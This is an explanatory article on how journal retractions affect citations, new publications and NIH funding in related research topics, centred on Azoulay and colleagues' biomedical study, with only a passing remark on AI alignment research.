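# How retractions and misconduct affect related research, and what this implies for AI alignment

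## What is a retraction, and how can its effect on other work be measured?

A retraction is a public notice from a scientific journal that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. The notice concerns one paper, but other scientists may also stop citing the authors' earlier work, avoid their former co-authors, or drop the topic. An effect on work or people that the notice does not concern is called a spillover.

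Researchers have measured spillovers mostly in biomedicine, which has many retractions and a public index detailed enough to show which papers share a topic. Spillovers also matter for AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Researchers in that field rarely mark an error with a formal retraction. No published study seems to have measured how a discredited result affects related alignment work, so any conclusions about alignment have to be inferred from other sciences.

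### Notices, errors and misconduct

Most large publishers follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). COPE reserves retraction for papers with flaws so serious that nobody can rely on the findings, and NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a standard for labelling such papers, uses the same definition. A retracted paper normally stays online with a clear label. Publishers take the text down only in rare cases, such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy, and CREC calls this a removal.

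A correction fixes part of a paper and leaves the rest unchanged. It is appropriate when an error is small, does not affect the conclusions and involves no misconduct, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. An expression of concern warns readers that a paper is in doubt while someone investigates. Under COPE's 2025 guidance, editors should publish one when they find the doubts credible but cannot yet choose between correction and retraction, for instance because an investigation will take months. Some of these warnings are never resolved and stay attached to the paper. Journals also use these terms inconsistently, and some label retractions "erratum" or "withdrawal", according to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*.

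COPE's definition of retraction expressly includes honest error, although many readers take a retraction to mean fraud. An honest error is a mistake made without intent to deceive, such as a contaminated sample or a bug in the analysis code. The US government definition quoted by NISO defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), *Scientific Misconduct*, are broader and also cover deliberate failure to disclose conflicts of interest.

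PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers, treats retractions for honest error and for misconduct alike, according to the US National Library of Medicine's policy, *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*. Anyone who wants to compare the two has to read the notices one by one. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) did this in *Retractions* for 1,104 biomedical papers published by 2007 and retracted by 2009. For each paper, they asked separately whether the findings still stand and whether the authors meant to deceive.

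Whether a retracted paper's findings are reliable and whether anyone is to blame are separate questions, and their answers differ more often than one might expect. In 202 cases the findings remained as good as before, for example because a publisher had printed an article twice or the authors had used valid data without permission. In 289 the findings were in doubt, typically after others had failed to reproduce them. In 589 the findings were worthless. Of these, 31% were honest mistakes and another 8% were cases where intent was unclear, so an innocent mistake can destroy a result as thoroughly as fraud does. The researchers could not find a notice for the remaining 24 papers. The US National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, which summarises a report of November 2026, recommends that journals assess whether a paper is reliable separately from a university's inquiry into who is to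 blame.

### Who starts a retraction, and what readers learn from it

PubMed accepts a retraction notice from an author or the author's lawyer, from the dean, department head or laboratory director where the work took place, or from the journal's editor. The medical editors' committee prefers that the original authors sign the retraction, but it allows an editor to act alone if they refuse. The initial complaint may come from someone with no formal role, often a volunteer who looks for doctored images or impossible numbers. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, reports in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that COPE now lets editors credit such a person in the notice. COPE also tells editors not to delay a retraction until a university has finished investigating.

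Retraction notices vary greatly in how much they explain. Azoulay and colleagues found that some were a single sentence while others gave the full rationale. Nancy Chescheir, who chairs COPE, complained to Retraction Watch that sometimes a notice "will just say this paper has been retracted", and sometimes not even that much. Researchers who have to classify a one-line notice as honest error or misconduct must partly guess or look elsewhere, and wrong guesses obscure any difference between the two.

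### How many papers journals retract, and why

Retraction used to be very rare. Azoulay and colleagues put the odds at about 1 paper in 10,000, regardless of the database. In *Mapping Academic Integrity*, Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2026) counted more than 49,000 retracted articles among nearly 42 million published between 2000 and 2024, a rate of 11.82 per 10,000. For articles published in 2022, the rate is 42.58 per 10,000.

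Retraction notices reached a record in 2023. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) cites a count from that year of more than 10,000 retracted papers, and the later tally by Zhou and colleagues, who had more time to collect records, has over 14,000 notices. They count over 10,000 more in 2024 and over 9,000 in 2025, which brought their database to more than 62,000 retracted papers. The yearly number has fallen, but it would still have been a record a few years earlier. Retraction rates for recently published papers will probably rise, since journals take time to investigate.

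Most of the surge comes from organised fraud. Zhou and colleagues list fake peer review, citation manipulation, machine-generated text and paper mills, which are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. Publishers tend to discover and retract these papers in batches. For example, Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that one journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026, during an inquiry into suspected paper-mill activity.

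Average retraction rates are hard to interpret because papers can be retracted in large batches. Oppenlaender found about 4 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi, which has retracted more than 11,000 papers. At the Association for Computing Machinery, a single incident accounts for 98.3% of the 354 retractions. Retractions are also unevenly spread across disciplines. Zhou and colleagues report 3.49 retractions per 10,000 papers in physics, 14.65 in clinical and life sciences, and 33.97 in electrical engineering and computer science. Within that last group, human-computer interaction reaches about 900 per 10,000, mostly from one small topic, AI-enhanced learning. A high rate may mean that many authors cheated or that a publisher began checking for problems, and a low rate may reflect a lack of checking.

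Much of the spillover research rests on retractions from the 1990s and 2000s, which often concerned papers that other laboratories were trying to build on. Paper-mill products, now a larger share of retractions, may never have had serious readers. Estimates from the older cases therefore may not apply to the effect of retracting them on the neighbouring literature.

### Where the harm can appear

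A retraction can do damage in four places, most obviously to the retracted paper itself, which should lose citations because the notice is meant to discourage them.

A retraction may also cast doubt on the authors' other papers, sometimes with good reason. Under the medical editors' rules, nobody can assume an author's previous work is valid after a fraud, and editors may ask the author's institution to vouch for it. An honest coding error in one paper gives much weaker grounds for doubting the rest.

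A retraction can also affect collaborators, people who have published with the authors on other occasions. Their careers and later partnerships can change even if they did not work on the retracted paper.

Finally, related papers are those on the same narrow topic by people with no connection to the retracted paper's authors. To find them, Azoulay and colleagues used PubMed's measure of similarity, which relies on subject keywords assigned by professional indexers. They excluded every paper that shared an author with the retracted one, so that personal association could not explain their results. They also kept only papers published before the retraction, so that it could not have influenced the papers' content.

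A retraction could raise or lower citations to related papers. Scientists who can no longer cite the retracted paper might cite related ones instead, or they might turn away from the whole line of work. Azoulay and colleagues found that related papers lose citations on balance. A topic can also lose new entrants and grant money. Measuring those losses requires counting new papers and funding each year, because citations to old papers don't capture them.

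### Why a before-and-after count misleads

Comparing citations to related papers before and after a retraction is an unreliable way to measure its effect, because citations fall anyway as papers age and readers move on to newer ones. Topics also grow, peak and slowly fade. If scandals tend to break in busy fields near their peak, citations would decline afterwards with or without the scandal.

Measuring a retraction's effect requires an estimate of how the related papers would have fared without the retraction. This estimate comes from control papers, which are similar papers that the retraction did not affect. Azoulay and colleagues used the articles printed immediately before and after each related paper in the same journal issue. These articles match the related paper in age and journal, and the order of articles within an issue is close to random.

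Difference-in-differences compares the two groups by subtracting the change in the control group from the change in the affected group.

| | Citations a year before | Citations a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related papers | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Control papers | 10 | 8.5 | −1.5 |

The related papers lost two citations, but the control papers lost 1.5 with no related retraction, so the retraction accounts for only 0.5 of the loss. Without it, the related papers would have received about 8.5 citations a year, so the citation penalty is 0.5 divided by 8.5, or about 6%. A before-and-after count would include the whole loss and overstate the penalty at 20%.

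The two groups must be on the same trend before the retraction, though they don't have to start at the same level as they do in the table. If the topic was already fading faster than the rest of the journal, the method would count that extra decline as an effect of the retraction. Researchers can test for this by comparing the groups over the years before the notice, when the difference between them should stay about the same.

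The scandal could also reduce citations to the control papers, perhaps because readers lose faith in the whole journal. Some of the 1.5 lost citations in the example would then be due to the scandal too, and the true penalty would be larger than 6%. Azoulay and colleagues thought this risk was small because the topics they studied were very narrow areas of biomedicine, and the related papers cited the retracted work almost a hundred times as often as the control papers did.

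The 589 retractions that wiped out a paper's findings came from only 334 cases. Nearly 60% of them belonged to a case with more than one retraction, such as a fraudster with several papers or a contaminated material that several studies had used. Treating the retractions as independent experiments would make the estimates look more certain than they are, so Azoulay and colleagues calculated their margins of error by case.

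### What a citation can and cannot show

A citation shows that an author mentioned a paper. Across thousands of papers, citations are a usable though noisy measure of attention, especially if one excludes self-citations, as Azoulay and colleagues did.

Citation counts are a poor guide to trust because they don't distinguish between papers that scientists accept, dispute or have barely read. Even a citation to a retracted paper is ambiguous. *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025), a presentation to the National Academies, estimates that only about 5% of such citations acknowledge the retraction. Many of the other citing authors may not have known about it. Retraction Watch describes a study of 1,181 citations to retracted papers on Wikipedia. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction and about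 a fifth afterwards with no warning to readers. Just over a quarter openly noted the retraction.

Citations also make it hard to tell whether a paper was used. Azoulay and colleagues point out that authors sometimes deliberately omit a citation to make their own contribution look larger. This is easier to get away with when the omitted paper is closely related to a retracted one, because a referee is less likely to insist on citing it. The related paper then loses a citation even though someone built on it. Azoulay and colleagues could not distinguish this from a real loss of interest in their data.

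Citation counts are least useful for measuring quality. A sound paper loses citations when people abandon its topic, just as a flawed one does, so the drop doesn't show whether they were right to leave. An average penalty of 6% could also mean that a few related papers lost most of their citations while the others lost none.

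## How much does a topic lose when one of its papers is retracted?

After a retraction, other papers on the same topic lose about 6% of their yearly citations, and the topic attracts about a quarter fewer new papers than it otherwise would. Both estimates come from a study by Azoulay and colleagues, published in 2015. They cover only biomedical retractions up to 2009, and nobody seems to have repeated the full analysis on newer cases. The effect also varies widely. Some kinds of retraction did no measurable harm to related papers, while papers in the worst-hit groups lost about 15% of their citations.

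### What counts as a topic

In this study, a topic is the set of papers that PubMed's "related articles" algorithm returns for the retracted paper. The algorithm uses keywords that PubMed's indexers choose from a fixed list of more than 26,000 terms, with about 11 for a typical paper. The indexers ignore the paper's reference list and take no input from its authors, so authors can't move their paper into a fashionable topic or out of a discredited one. But these topics may not match the communities that scientists feel they belong to.

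The algorithm returned a median of 121 papers per retraction. Azoulay and colleagues kept only original research that had at least one citation and had appeared in the ten years before the retraction, and they excluded papers that shared an author with the retracted one. This left an average of 59 papers per topic for retractions that voided the findings, or about six per year. A topic in this sense is much smaller than what most people would call a field, closer to the role of one protein in one disease than to cancer research.

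For the 1,104 retractions, the researchers followed about 60,000 related papers and 110,000 control papers. In the topics where the findings were void, only 7.9% of the related papers published after the retracted paper cited it. Any topic-wide loss therefore falls mostly on people who had not visibly relied on the bad result.

To estimate the loss, the researchers modelled the citations that each paper receives in each year:

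expected citations = exp(b × R + age + year + paper)

R is 1 for related papers from the year after the retraction onwards, and 0 for related papers before that and for all control papers. The terms for age and calendar year account for the rise and fall in citations that all papers go through. The last term accounts for whatever stays constant about a paper, such as the prestige of its journal. The coefficient b measures the extra change among related papers, and it corresponds to a percentage loss of 1 − exp(b). For all retractions together, b was −0.059, which is a 5.7% loss in citations. The standard error of b was 0.013, so the 95% range for the loss is roughly 3% to 8%.

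### How the loss depends on what became of the findings

Most of the retractions that did not invalidate the findings were for duplicate publication (90) or plagiarism (78). The papers with invalid findings include 347 with fake data and 208 with serious mistakes.

The group in doubt includes 78 papers whose results could not be reproduced, 62 with errors that invalidated only part of the results or left their validity unclear, and 31 that faced vague questions about validity. Another 28 involved disputes between authors, and 36 had notices with too little information to classify.

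| Status of the findings | Retractions | Loss for the retracted paper | Loss for related papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still stand | 202 | 38% | none detected |
| In doubt | 289 | 66% | 8.7% |
| Void | 589 | 73% | 6.2% |
| All, including 24 without a notice | 1,104 | 69% | 5.7% |

When a retracted paper's findings still stood, related papers were cited about 4% more than their controls. The margin of error runs from a 2% loss to a 10% gain, so the safest reading is that there was no effect. The retracted papers themselves still lost 38% of their citations, so scientists evidently react to such notices, but they don't avoid related work when the notice gives them no reason to doubt the science.

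Topics lost about as much when a retraction left a paper's findings in doubt as when the findings were proven false. The estimated loss is slightly higher for doubtful findings, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Scientists apparently moved away without waiting for a clear verdict. The uninformative notices in this group may be part of the reason. A reader who learns only that a paper was retracted cannot tell which neighbouring results share its problem, and may avoid all of them. Azoulay and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also studied only retractions, so their result does not show whether an expression of concern, which leaves a paper in place but under suspicion, has a similar effect.

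Cases with several retractions raise the average loss. If someone fakes a dozen papers on one subject, the dozen retractions have overlapping topics and can affect the same neighbouring papers repeatedly. When the researchers kept only the earliest retraction in each case, the loss fell to 3.7%, with a 95% range from just under 1% to nearly 7%.

That estimate appears to leave out the retractions whose findings stand, because it covers 572 cases, close to the 573 in the study's other estimate without that group, while the full sample has 770. If so, it should be compared with the 6% to 9% in the table, and looking only at first retractions cuts the estimated damage roughly in half. 3.7% is a better guide than 5.7% to how a single bad paper affects related papers. Even 3.7% may be too high, because later retractions in the same case could still have hurt the same papers.

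### How much this adds up to

A loss of 6% is small next to the 69% that the retracted paper itself loses. Azoulay and colleagues also compared the losses case by case and found the same proportion, with related papers losing about one citation for every ten that the retracted paper lost.

In more recent years, retracted papers themselves seem to have lost about the same share of their citations as before. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) covers 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021. Before retraction, they received about 1.3 times as many citations as control papers from the same journal and year. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the first year after retraction and 0.47 in the second. The fall from 1.3 to 0.47 is a loss of about 64% relative to the controls, close to the older estimate. It is unknown whether related papers still lose a tenth as much.

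Each related paper loses few citations, but a topic contains many papers, so the losses add up. The average loss was 0.173 citations per paper per year, or a little more than one citation per paper over the whole period. Azoulay and colleagues multiplied the yearly loss by the number of papers in an average topic and the number of years they could observe, and arrived at about 75 lost citations per topic. They compare this to deleting one paper from the top 7% by long-run citations. It is also more than the 45 citations that the average retracted paper with void findings had received by mid-2012.

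In the years before a retraction, related and control papers followed the same trend, which supports comparing them. Afterwards, the gap between them widened steadily over ten years of follow-up. However, the citation data end in 2011, so only retractions from 2001 or earlier had the full ten years. The widening could therefore partly reflect a difference between older and newer retractions.

Azoulay and colleagues could not find out where the missing citations went. If scientists moved to a better topic, science as a whole may have lost nothing, and the 75 citations are a loss only for those who stayed.

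### Which topics and papers lose most

For the remaining comparisons, the researchers used only the 589 retractions that voided the findings. Related papers lost 14.4% of their citations in active topics and 3.4% in the others. The researchers called a topic active, or "hot", if it ranked in the top quarter for the share of its papers published in roughly the three years before the retraction.

Similarly, related papers lost about 11% in the most crowded quarter of topics and about 1% elsewhere, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers measured crowding by how close the 25th closest paper was to the retracted one. The closer it was, the more crowded the topic.

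Azoulay and colleagues take these results as a sign that competition makes the damage worse. This is plausible because scientists in a busy area have many other papers to cite and many rivals who may be watching.

The result for active topics may have a simpler explanation. The researchers also found that only papers published in the three years before a retraction lost citations, while older papers were largely unaffected. Active topics have many recent papers by definition, so the two results may reflect the same effect. Because the researchers tested each characteristic separately, we can't tell from their estimates which one matters. Either way, it makes sense that older papers were largely unaffected, because other scientists have had time to check and use them, and their reputation no longer depends on what happens to related papers.

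The papers that PubMed's algorithm ranked closest to the retracted paper accounted for most of the loss. Results based on similarity scores instead of ranks were noisier, but the drop again seemed sharper among the closest fifth of papers.

Among related papers published after the retracted one, those that had cited it lost 14.8%, while the others lost about 2%, which could easily be chance. Some of the heavier loss is probably deserved, because a paper that builds on a false result may itself be wrong. But a citation is weak evidence of that, because authors often cite papers in passing, and the estimate does not separate papers that needed the false result from those that only mentioned it.

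The pattern is reversed among older papers. Those that the retracted paper had cited gained 6.1% in citations after the retraction, while other older papers on the topic lost about 7%. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists who stay in the topic build on earlier, unretracted work instead. If so, a retraction partly redirects attention within a topic. The gain offsets little of the topic's overall loss, because the retracted papers had cited only 6.1% of the older papers related to them.

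Related papers lost 8.0% when the retracted paper was in the top quarter by citations and 3.9% when it was not, but this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence is firmer for the retracted papers themselves. *Retraction Models and Data* (2026) tests the idea that news of a retraction spreads better when many people already know the finding, and reports significantly larger drops in citations for highly cited papers. If more readers know about a retraction, related papers could lose more too, but the older study had too few cases to confirm this.

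Retractions for fraud also did more harm than retractions for honest error, and university scientists reacted more strongly than those in companies. Both results are mainly relevant to why scientists leave a topic.

### Fewer new papers

To see whether scientists also stop producing new work, Azoulay and colleagues counted the related papers published each year, including after the retraction. They excluded 24 topics with less than five years of history, leaving 565. For comparison, they built 1,076 control topics in the same way around the papers printed next to the retracted ones.

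The table converts their estimates into percentages, with ranges calculated from their reported standard errors. The NIH is the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States.

| Yearly measure | Estimate of b | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New related papers | −0.309 | −27% | −39% to −11% |
| Only papers with a similarity score of at least 80% | −0.433 | −35% | −53% to −10% |
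| Only papers among the ten closest | −0.271 | −24% | −42% to about 0 |
| In high-impact journals | −0.333 | −28% | −43% to −10% |
| In other journals | −0.240 | −21% | −34% to −6% |
| NIH grants | −1.152 | −68% | −75% to −61% |
| NIH dollars | −1.363 | −74% | −81% to −66% |

The 27% drop amounts to only about one paper a year, because these topics produced about four papers a year on average. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, since every version of the estimate is negative. The size of the drop is much less certain and could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

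Azoulay and colleagues' estimates only partly support their claim that the effect grows when they define the topic more strictly. The loss rises to 35% when they keep only papers above a similarity threshold, but falls slightly to 24%, which is barely distinguishable from zero, when they keep only the ten closest papers. Neither estimate is precise, because under strict definitions an average topic gets a new paper only once every three to five years. The loss was similar in high-impact and other journals, so the missing papers were not mainly weak ones, at least judging by journal impact factor.

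The fall in new papers helps to explain the fall in citations, because fewer new papers on a topic means fewer citations to earlier ones. But new papers fell by 27% and citations by only about 6%. If all citations to a topic came from within it, the two should eventually have fallen by similar shares. Most citations to these papers presumably come from outside the narrow boundaries that the algorithm draws, from people who use a result without working on the topic themselves. A drop in citations may therefore understate how many specialists have left.

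After a retraction, topics lost more citations when the first author was at fault than when the last author was. In biomedicine the first author is usually a junior scientist who did most of the work, and the last author usually heads the laboratory. First and middle authors were also less likely than last authors to publish in the topic again. The drop therefore does not seem to happen because laboratory heads lose their positions and stop training new people in the topic, although the departure of junior authors may account for some of it.

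A retraction might also coincide with the end of a fad. A spectacular false result can draw many people into a topic for a short time, and their departure would look like an effect of the retraction even if most of them would have left anyway. The flat trend in citations before the retraction is evidence against this explanation. It is harder to rule out for new papers, because their number directly reflects how fashionable a topic is.

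### Whether funders really withdrew

The largest number in the study is the 74% fall in NIH funding. The way the researchers measured funding does not support the conclusion that the US government almost entirely stops funding a topic after a retraction.

PubMed records which NIH grants a paper acknowledges but does not list grants by topic, so Azoulay and colleagues worked backwards from the papers. For each related paper, they looked for the most recent award or renewal of the acknowledged grant in the three years before publication, and counted that year's money towards the topic. A grant that led to no related paper within three years was not counted, even if the scientist had proposed to study that topic.

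Measured funding for a topic falls when fewer papers are published on it, because of how it is calculated. Suppose four laboratories each hold a $1 million grant and each publish one paper on the topic. After a retraction, one laboratory uses its grant to study something else. NIH still pays out $4 million, but the measured funding for the topic falls by 25%. The whole grant disappears from the count even if the topic was only a small part of the project.

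This cannot easily explain the entire fall in funding. If funding had fallen only in proportion to the number of papers, it would have dropped by about 27%. It dropped by 74%, which implies that NIH funding per remaining paper also fell, by roughly 65%. This comparison is rough because the funding data stop in 2007, four years before the publication data, and leave out topics that never had an NIH-funded paper.

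The excess may mean that NIH approved fewer applications in these topics or that scientists submitted fewer. It may also mean that scientists with NIH grants left these topics sooner than those without, perhaps because their grants let them start something new. In that case, measured funding would fall sharply without anyone at NIH changing their mind about the topics.

The method can also err in the other direction, by understating the fall in funding. It counts a grant in the year of the award, but the paper used to identify the grant may appear up to three years later. If a scientist won a grant two years before a retraction and then changed topic because of it, the grant is not counted in the topic's funding before the retraction. That makes both the earlier funding and the later fall look smaller than they were.

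The result is best read as a fall in published NIH-funded work on the topic. Showing that funders withdrew would require data on applications and award decisions, with each application classified by its topic when it was submitted.

### Attempts to test the result

Ben Jones, a Northwestern University economist who was not involved in the study, praised its "rigorous empirical methods" in MIT News' *Should scientists handle retractions differently?*. The most direct challenge to the study came a year after its publication, when Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues (2016) concluded in *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* that the damage from a retraction does not spread to related papers at all.

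One study started from 2,659 retracted papers in all disciplines. For each one, the study took the first paper to cite it and the paper with the most similar reference list, and compared each of these with two control papers from the same journal and date that had a similar citation history. Neither group showed any sign of losing citations after the retraction. The first citing papers received a median of 5 citations, the same as their controls, and the papers with similar references received a median of 5, against 4 for their controls. The same method did detect a loss for the retracted papers themselves, which received a median of 2 citations, against 6 for their controls.

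However, this test could easily miss a loss of 6%, which is only about 0.3 citations when the median is 5. Shuai and colleagues had about 2,000 papers of each kind, whereas Azoulay and colleagues followed 60,000 related papers year by year. Shuai and colleagues also combined all kinds of retraction. More than a quarter of those they classified were for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and Azoulay and colleagues found no spillover from retractions of that kind either.

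Their result for early citers is harder to reconcile with the larger study, in which papers that had cited the retracted one lost almost 15%. The results may conflict because the first paper to cite another is often older and better established by the time of the retraction, but nobody has checked this.

Shuai and colleagues also asked whether retractions make a topic less popular. They took the ten topics that appeared most often in the titles of retracted papers and tested whether a topic's retraction rate helps predict its later share of all publications. They found no significant link for seven topics and an effect close to zero for the other three. The topics were broad, such as "protein", "gene" and "cancer". The most frequent one, regulation of gene expression, had 107 retractions in 35 years, far too few to affect the popularity of such a large subject.

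The two studies are compatible if a retraction harms only closely related work. The finding that the closest papers lose the most is consistent with this. A retraction could then seriously weaken work on one mechanism without showing up in the discipline's statistics.

Azoulay and colleagues open their paper with a case that fits this reading, although they present it as an example of widespread harm. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. *Science* retracted the work within a year, after investigators found fraud. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the South Korean government reduced its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some scientists around the world left the field. In 2007 Harvard researchers showed that some of Hwang's lesser claims had contained useful insights into other ways of producing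 such cells.

*Between fraud and hope* (2018), a study of Korean stem cell research after the scandal, reports less damage. It finds only a temporary halt in Korean stem cell researchers' international publications, and says the government kept funding them because it still believed in the economic value of the work. The accounts of funding plainly conflict, but the accounts of publications could both be true, since researchers can drop a tainted method and continue with other stem cell work. A single case could not settle the question anyway, because there is no control to compare South Korea with.

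More recent studies have mostly followed citations instead of topics. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) traces citation links outward from retracted papers and compares citations over ten years with the number expected for papers of the same age. It concludes that the harm is widespread and long-lasting, which is consistent with the finding that papers lose more if they cited the retracted one. The study does not test whether papers with no citation link to a retracted paper suffer merely because they share its topic. *Innovations and Shocks to Industry Academia Collaboration* examines what happens to innovation at companies when their academic partners have papers retracted.

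Studies based on citation links also face a problem that has grown with organised fraud, because the linked papers may be fraudulent too. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* followed papers that were still in good standing in early 2024. The more retracted papers they cited, the more likely journals were to retract them over the next 2.75 years. Journals retracted 2.27% of the non-review papers that had five retracted references, which is a small share but many times the usual rate. Citing a paper-mill product was the strongest single predictor of retraction.

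Being cited by a retracted paper was at least as informative as citing one. In the older data, only the papers that a retracted paper had cited gained citations, apparently because scientists turned to them as safer. Paper mills often cite their own products, so for many recent retractions the cited papers may be part of the fraud. If papers related to a paper-mill product lose citations, that could be a sign that readers have noticed, and the 6% loss in the older cases gives little indication of how large the loss should be.

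## Do researchers leave because the topic is weak or because they fear for their reputation?

Researchers probably leave for both reasons, though nobody knows in what proportion. Under the learning explanation, they leave a topic because the retraction shows it is less promising or reliable than they thought. Under the stigma explanation, they leave because they fear being associated with it will harm their reputation. Azoulay and colleagues tried to tell these apart by comparing retractions for fraud with retractions for honest error, and university scientists with those in companies. Their results suggest that stigma accounts for some of the loss, but other explanations remain possible.

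After a retraction, an average topic gets about one fewer new paper a year than it otherwise would. Whether this drop is harmful depends on why researchers leave. It spares scientists wasted effort if the topic was a dead end, but delays or prevents useful results if the topic was sound.

Researchers who leave a topic because of what they learned from a retraction can still be making a mistake. For example, a scientist may wrongly conclude from one faked experiment that a whole mechanism doesn't exist. Leaving to avoid stigma can also be reasonable. A junior researcher who still believes in a topic has good reason to leave it if referees and hiring committees are likely to look down on it. A topic can therefore lose all its researchers even if every one of them privately thinks the science is fine.

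### Fraud and honest error

Azoulay and colleagues compared fraud with honest error among the 589 retractions that voided a paper's findings. Related papers lost 7.8% of their citations after a retraction for deception. After a retraction for honest error, they gained 1.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The retracted findings were unusable in both cases, so the difference suggests that other scientists cared about more than whether they could use the result.

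These estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for honest error runs from a 6% loss to a 10% gain, so honest errors may do some harm too. The extra loss from deception could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 17%. In 48 further cases the authors' intent was unclear, and related papers lost about as much as they did after deception, but there were too few cases to be sure.

Misconduct alone does not seem enough to drive scientists away. Most of the retractions that left the findings intact were for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and related papers lost nothing after them. This does not fit a simple stigma explanation, in which any scandal taints related work. Stigma could still explain the result if fabrication carries much more of it than copying, which is plausible, but we would also expect this result if scientists were reacting to the evidence.

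An anonymous referee suggested to Azoulay and colleagues another reason why fraud might do more damage than error. Scientists may reasonably expect more undiscovered fraud in a topic where someone has already cheated, whereas mistakes tend to be isolated. But some honest errors can undermine many papers at once, such as the contamination of cell cultures in many laboratories by HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that scientists might be reacting too little to honest errors, not too much to fraud.

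*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* uses more recent data. By the end of the study, journals had retracted 0.27% of the papers that cited one retracted paper and 0.035% of those that cited none. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work had roughly three times the odds of being retracted. The absolute risk was still low, so unless journals miss most of the fraud, one such citation is a weak reason to avoid a paper.

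The same study looked for clusters of retracted papers in the citation network. Two paper-mill papers were 52% to 68% more likely to fall in the same cluster than two control papers, but two papers retracted for other reasons were only 5% to 6% more likely to do so. Most of the older retractions behind the 7.8% estimate presumably resemble the second group, which makes hidden fraud in related papers a less convincing explanation. However, the clusters contained more than 13,000 papers on average, so the study could easily have missed small groups of fraudulent papers within a narrow topic.

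Fraud might also be a sign that a topic is exhausted, if people cheat because honest work no longer produces results. The damage was greatest in active topics, which Azoulay and colleagues argue is evidence against both exhaustion and hidden fraud. The argument works better against exhaustion, since a topic that attracts many new papers does not look exhausted. It is weak against hidden fraud, because an active topic has many recent papers that nobody has checked yet.

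Fraud may also do more damage to related papers because it gets more publicity. If so, the fraudulent papers themselves should lose more citations too. Azoulay and colleagues report that fraud still did more damage to related papers after they adjusted for how many citations the retracted paper itself lost, although they did not publish those estimates. This makes publicity among specialists a less likely explanation, but newspaper coverage of a scandal could still influence funders or scientists who never read the paper.

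The most serious problem with comparing fraud and error may be that fraud cases usually involve several retractions. About three-quarters of the retractions for deception belonged to a case with more than one retraction, compared with about two-fifths of the other retractions. Repeated retractions add to the average loss, and the comparison includes all of them, so some of the extra damage from fraud may come from the number of retractions rather than the dishonesty.

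### University and company scientists

University scientists' careers depend heavily on their peers' opinions, while company scientists' careers depend more on whether their work leads to a product. Azoulay and colleagues reasoned that if stigma drives people away, university scientists should avoid related papers more than company scientists do. If the topic has turned out to be weak, both groups should leave.

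They counted a citation as corporate if the citing paper listed at least one company address, which they recognised by abbreviations such as "Inc" or "GmbH". Nearly 90% of citations came from papers with no such address. Papers written jointly by university and company scientists count as corporate, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

The table shows how citations changed after a retraction that voided the findings. The last two columns separate related papers by whether any patent has cited them.

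| Source of citations | Retracted paper | All related papers | Not cited in a patent | Cited in a patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, public and non-profit institutes | −73% | −5.3% | −6.9% | −0.5% |
| Companies | −73% | −0.6% | −0.5% | −0.5% |

Both groups abandoned the retracted paper to the same extent, so company scientists had evidently heard about the retraction and taken it seriously. But company scientists kept citing the related papers almost as much as before. This is hard to explain if the retraction showed that the whole topic was unpromising, because a company wastes its own money when it pursues a dead end.

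The estimate for companies is imprecise, with a 95% range from a 5% loss to a 4% gain. On its own, it doesn't rule out a loss close to that among university scientists. But Azoulay and colleagues report that the difference between the groups is statistically significant at the 1% level.

The difference between university and company scientists also appears among more basic papers, so it doesn't seem to arise because company research tends to be more applied. Scientists doing applied work may find it easier to replace a retracted paper with another on the same topic. To test this explanation, Azoulay and colleagues separated the related papers by whether a patent had cited them, assuming that papers cited in patents are closer to practical use. The whole difference comes from papers that no patent has cited, which make up more than 90% of the related papers. University scientists cut their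 citations to these by 6.9%, and company scientists by 0.5%.

This check has a weakness, because it classifies the papers scientists cite rather than the work they do. A company scientist may cite a basic paper for an applied project.

University scientists hardly reduced their citations to papers that a patent had cited. This fits the learning explanation at least as well as the stigma explanation. Practical success might protect a paper's reputation, but a patent citation also suggests that someone found the result useful, which gives other scientists a reason to keep trusting it. The patent may also have come after the retraction, in which case the paper may have kept its academic citations and gained a patent citation because it was good. The difference between papers with and without a patent citation is also only borderline significant.

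Companies might also have kept citing related papers for reasons unrelated to reputation. A company with a drug in development can't change topics as easily as a university laboratory. It may also test published findings itself before relying on them, in which case it would learn little from a scandal elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues did not test either possibility.

### How strong the case for stigma is

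Azoulay and colleagues conclude that they cannot measure the relative importance of learning and stigma with their data. They nevertheless think that stigma plays an important role, and they call it "at the very least, plausible" that too few scientists work on the affected topics as a result. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, they wrote more cautiously that the evidence was consistent with fear for one's reputation, but that they could not rule out learning.

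In a press release, Dizikes (2014), *Retracted papers needlessly stigmatize and jeopardize solid research in related fields*, Azoulay acknowledged that topics hit by fraud might have less potential for further research than topics hit by error. Joshua Krieger, another of the researchers, said that funders and scientists should be more cautious about abandoning a field after misconduct, and should separate what they have learned about the science from their reaction to the disgrace.

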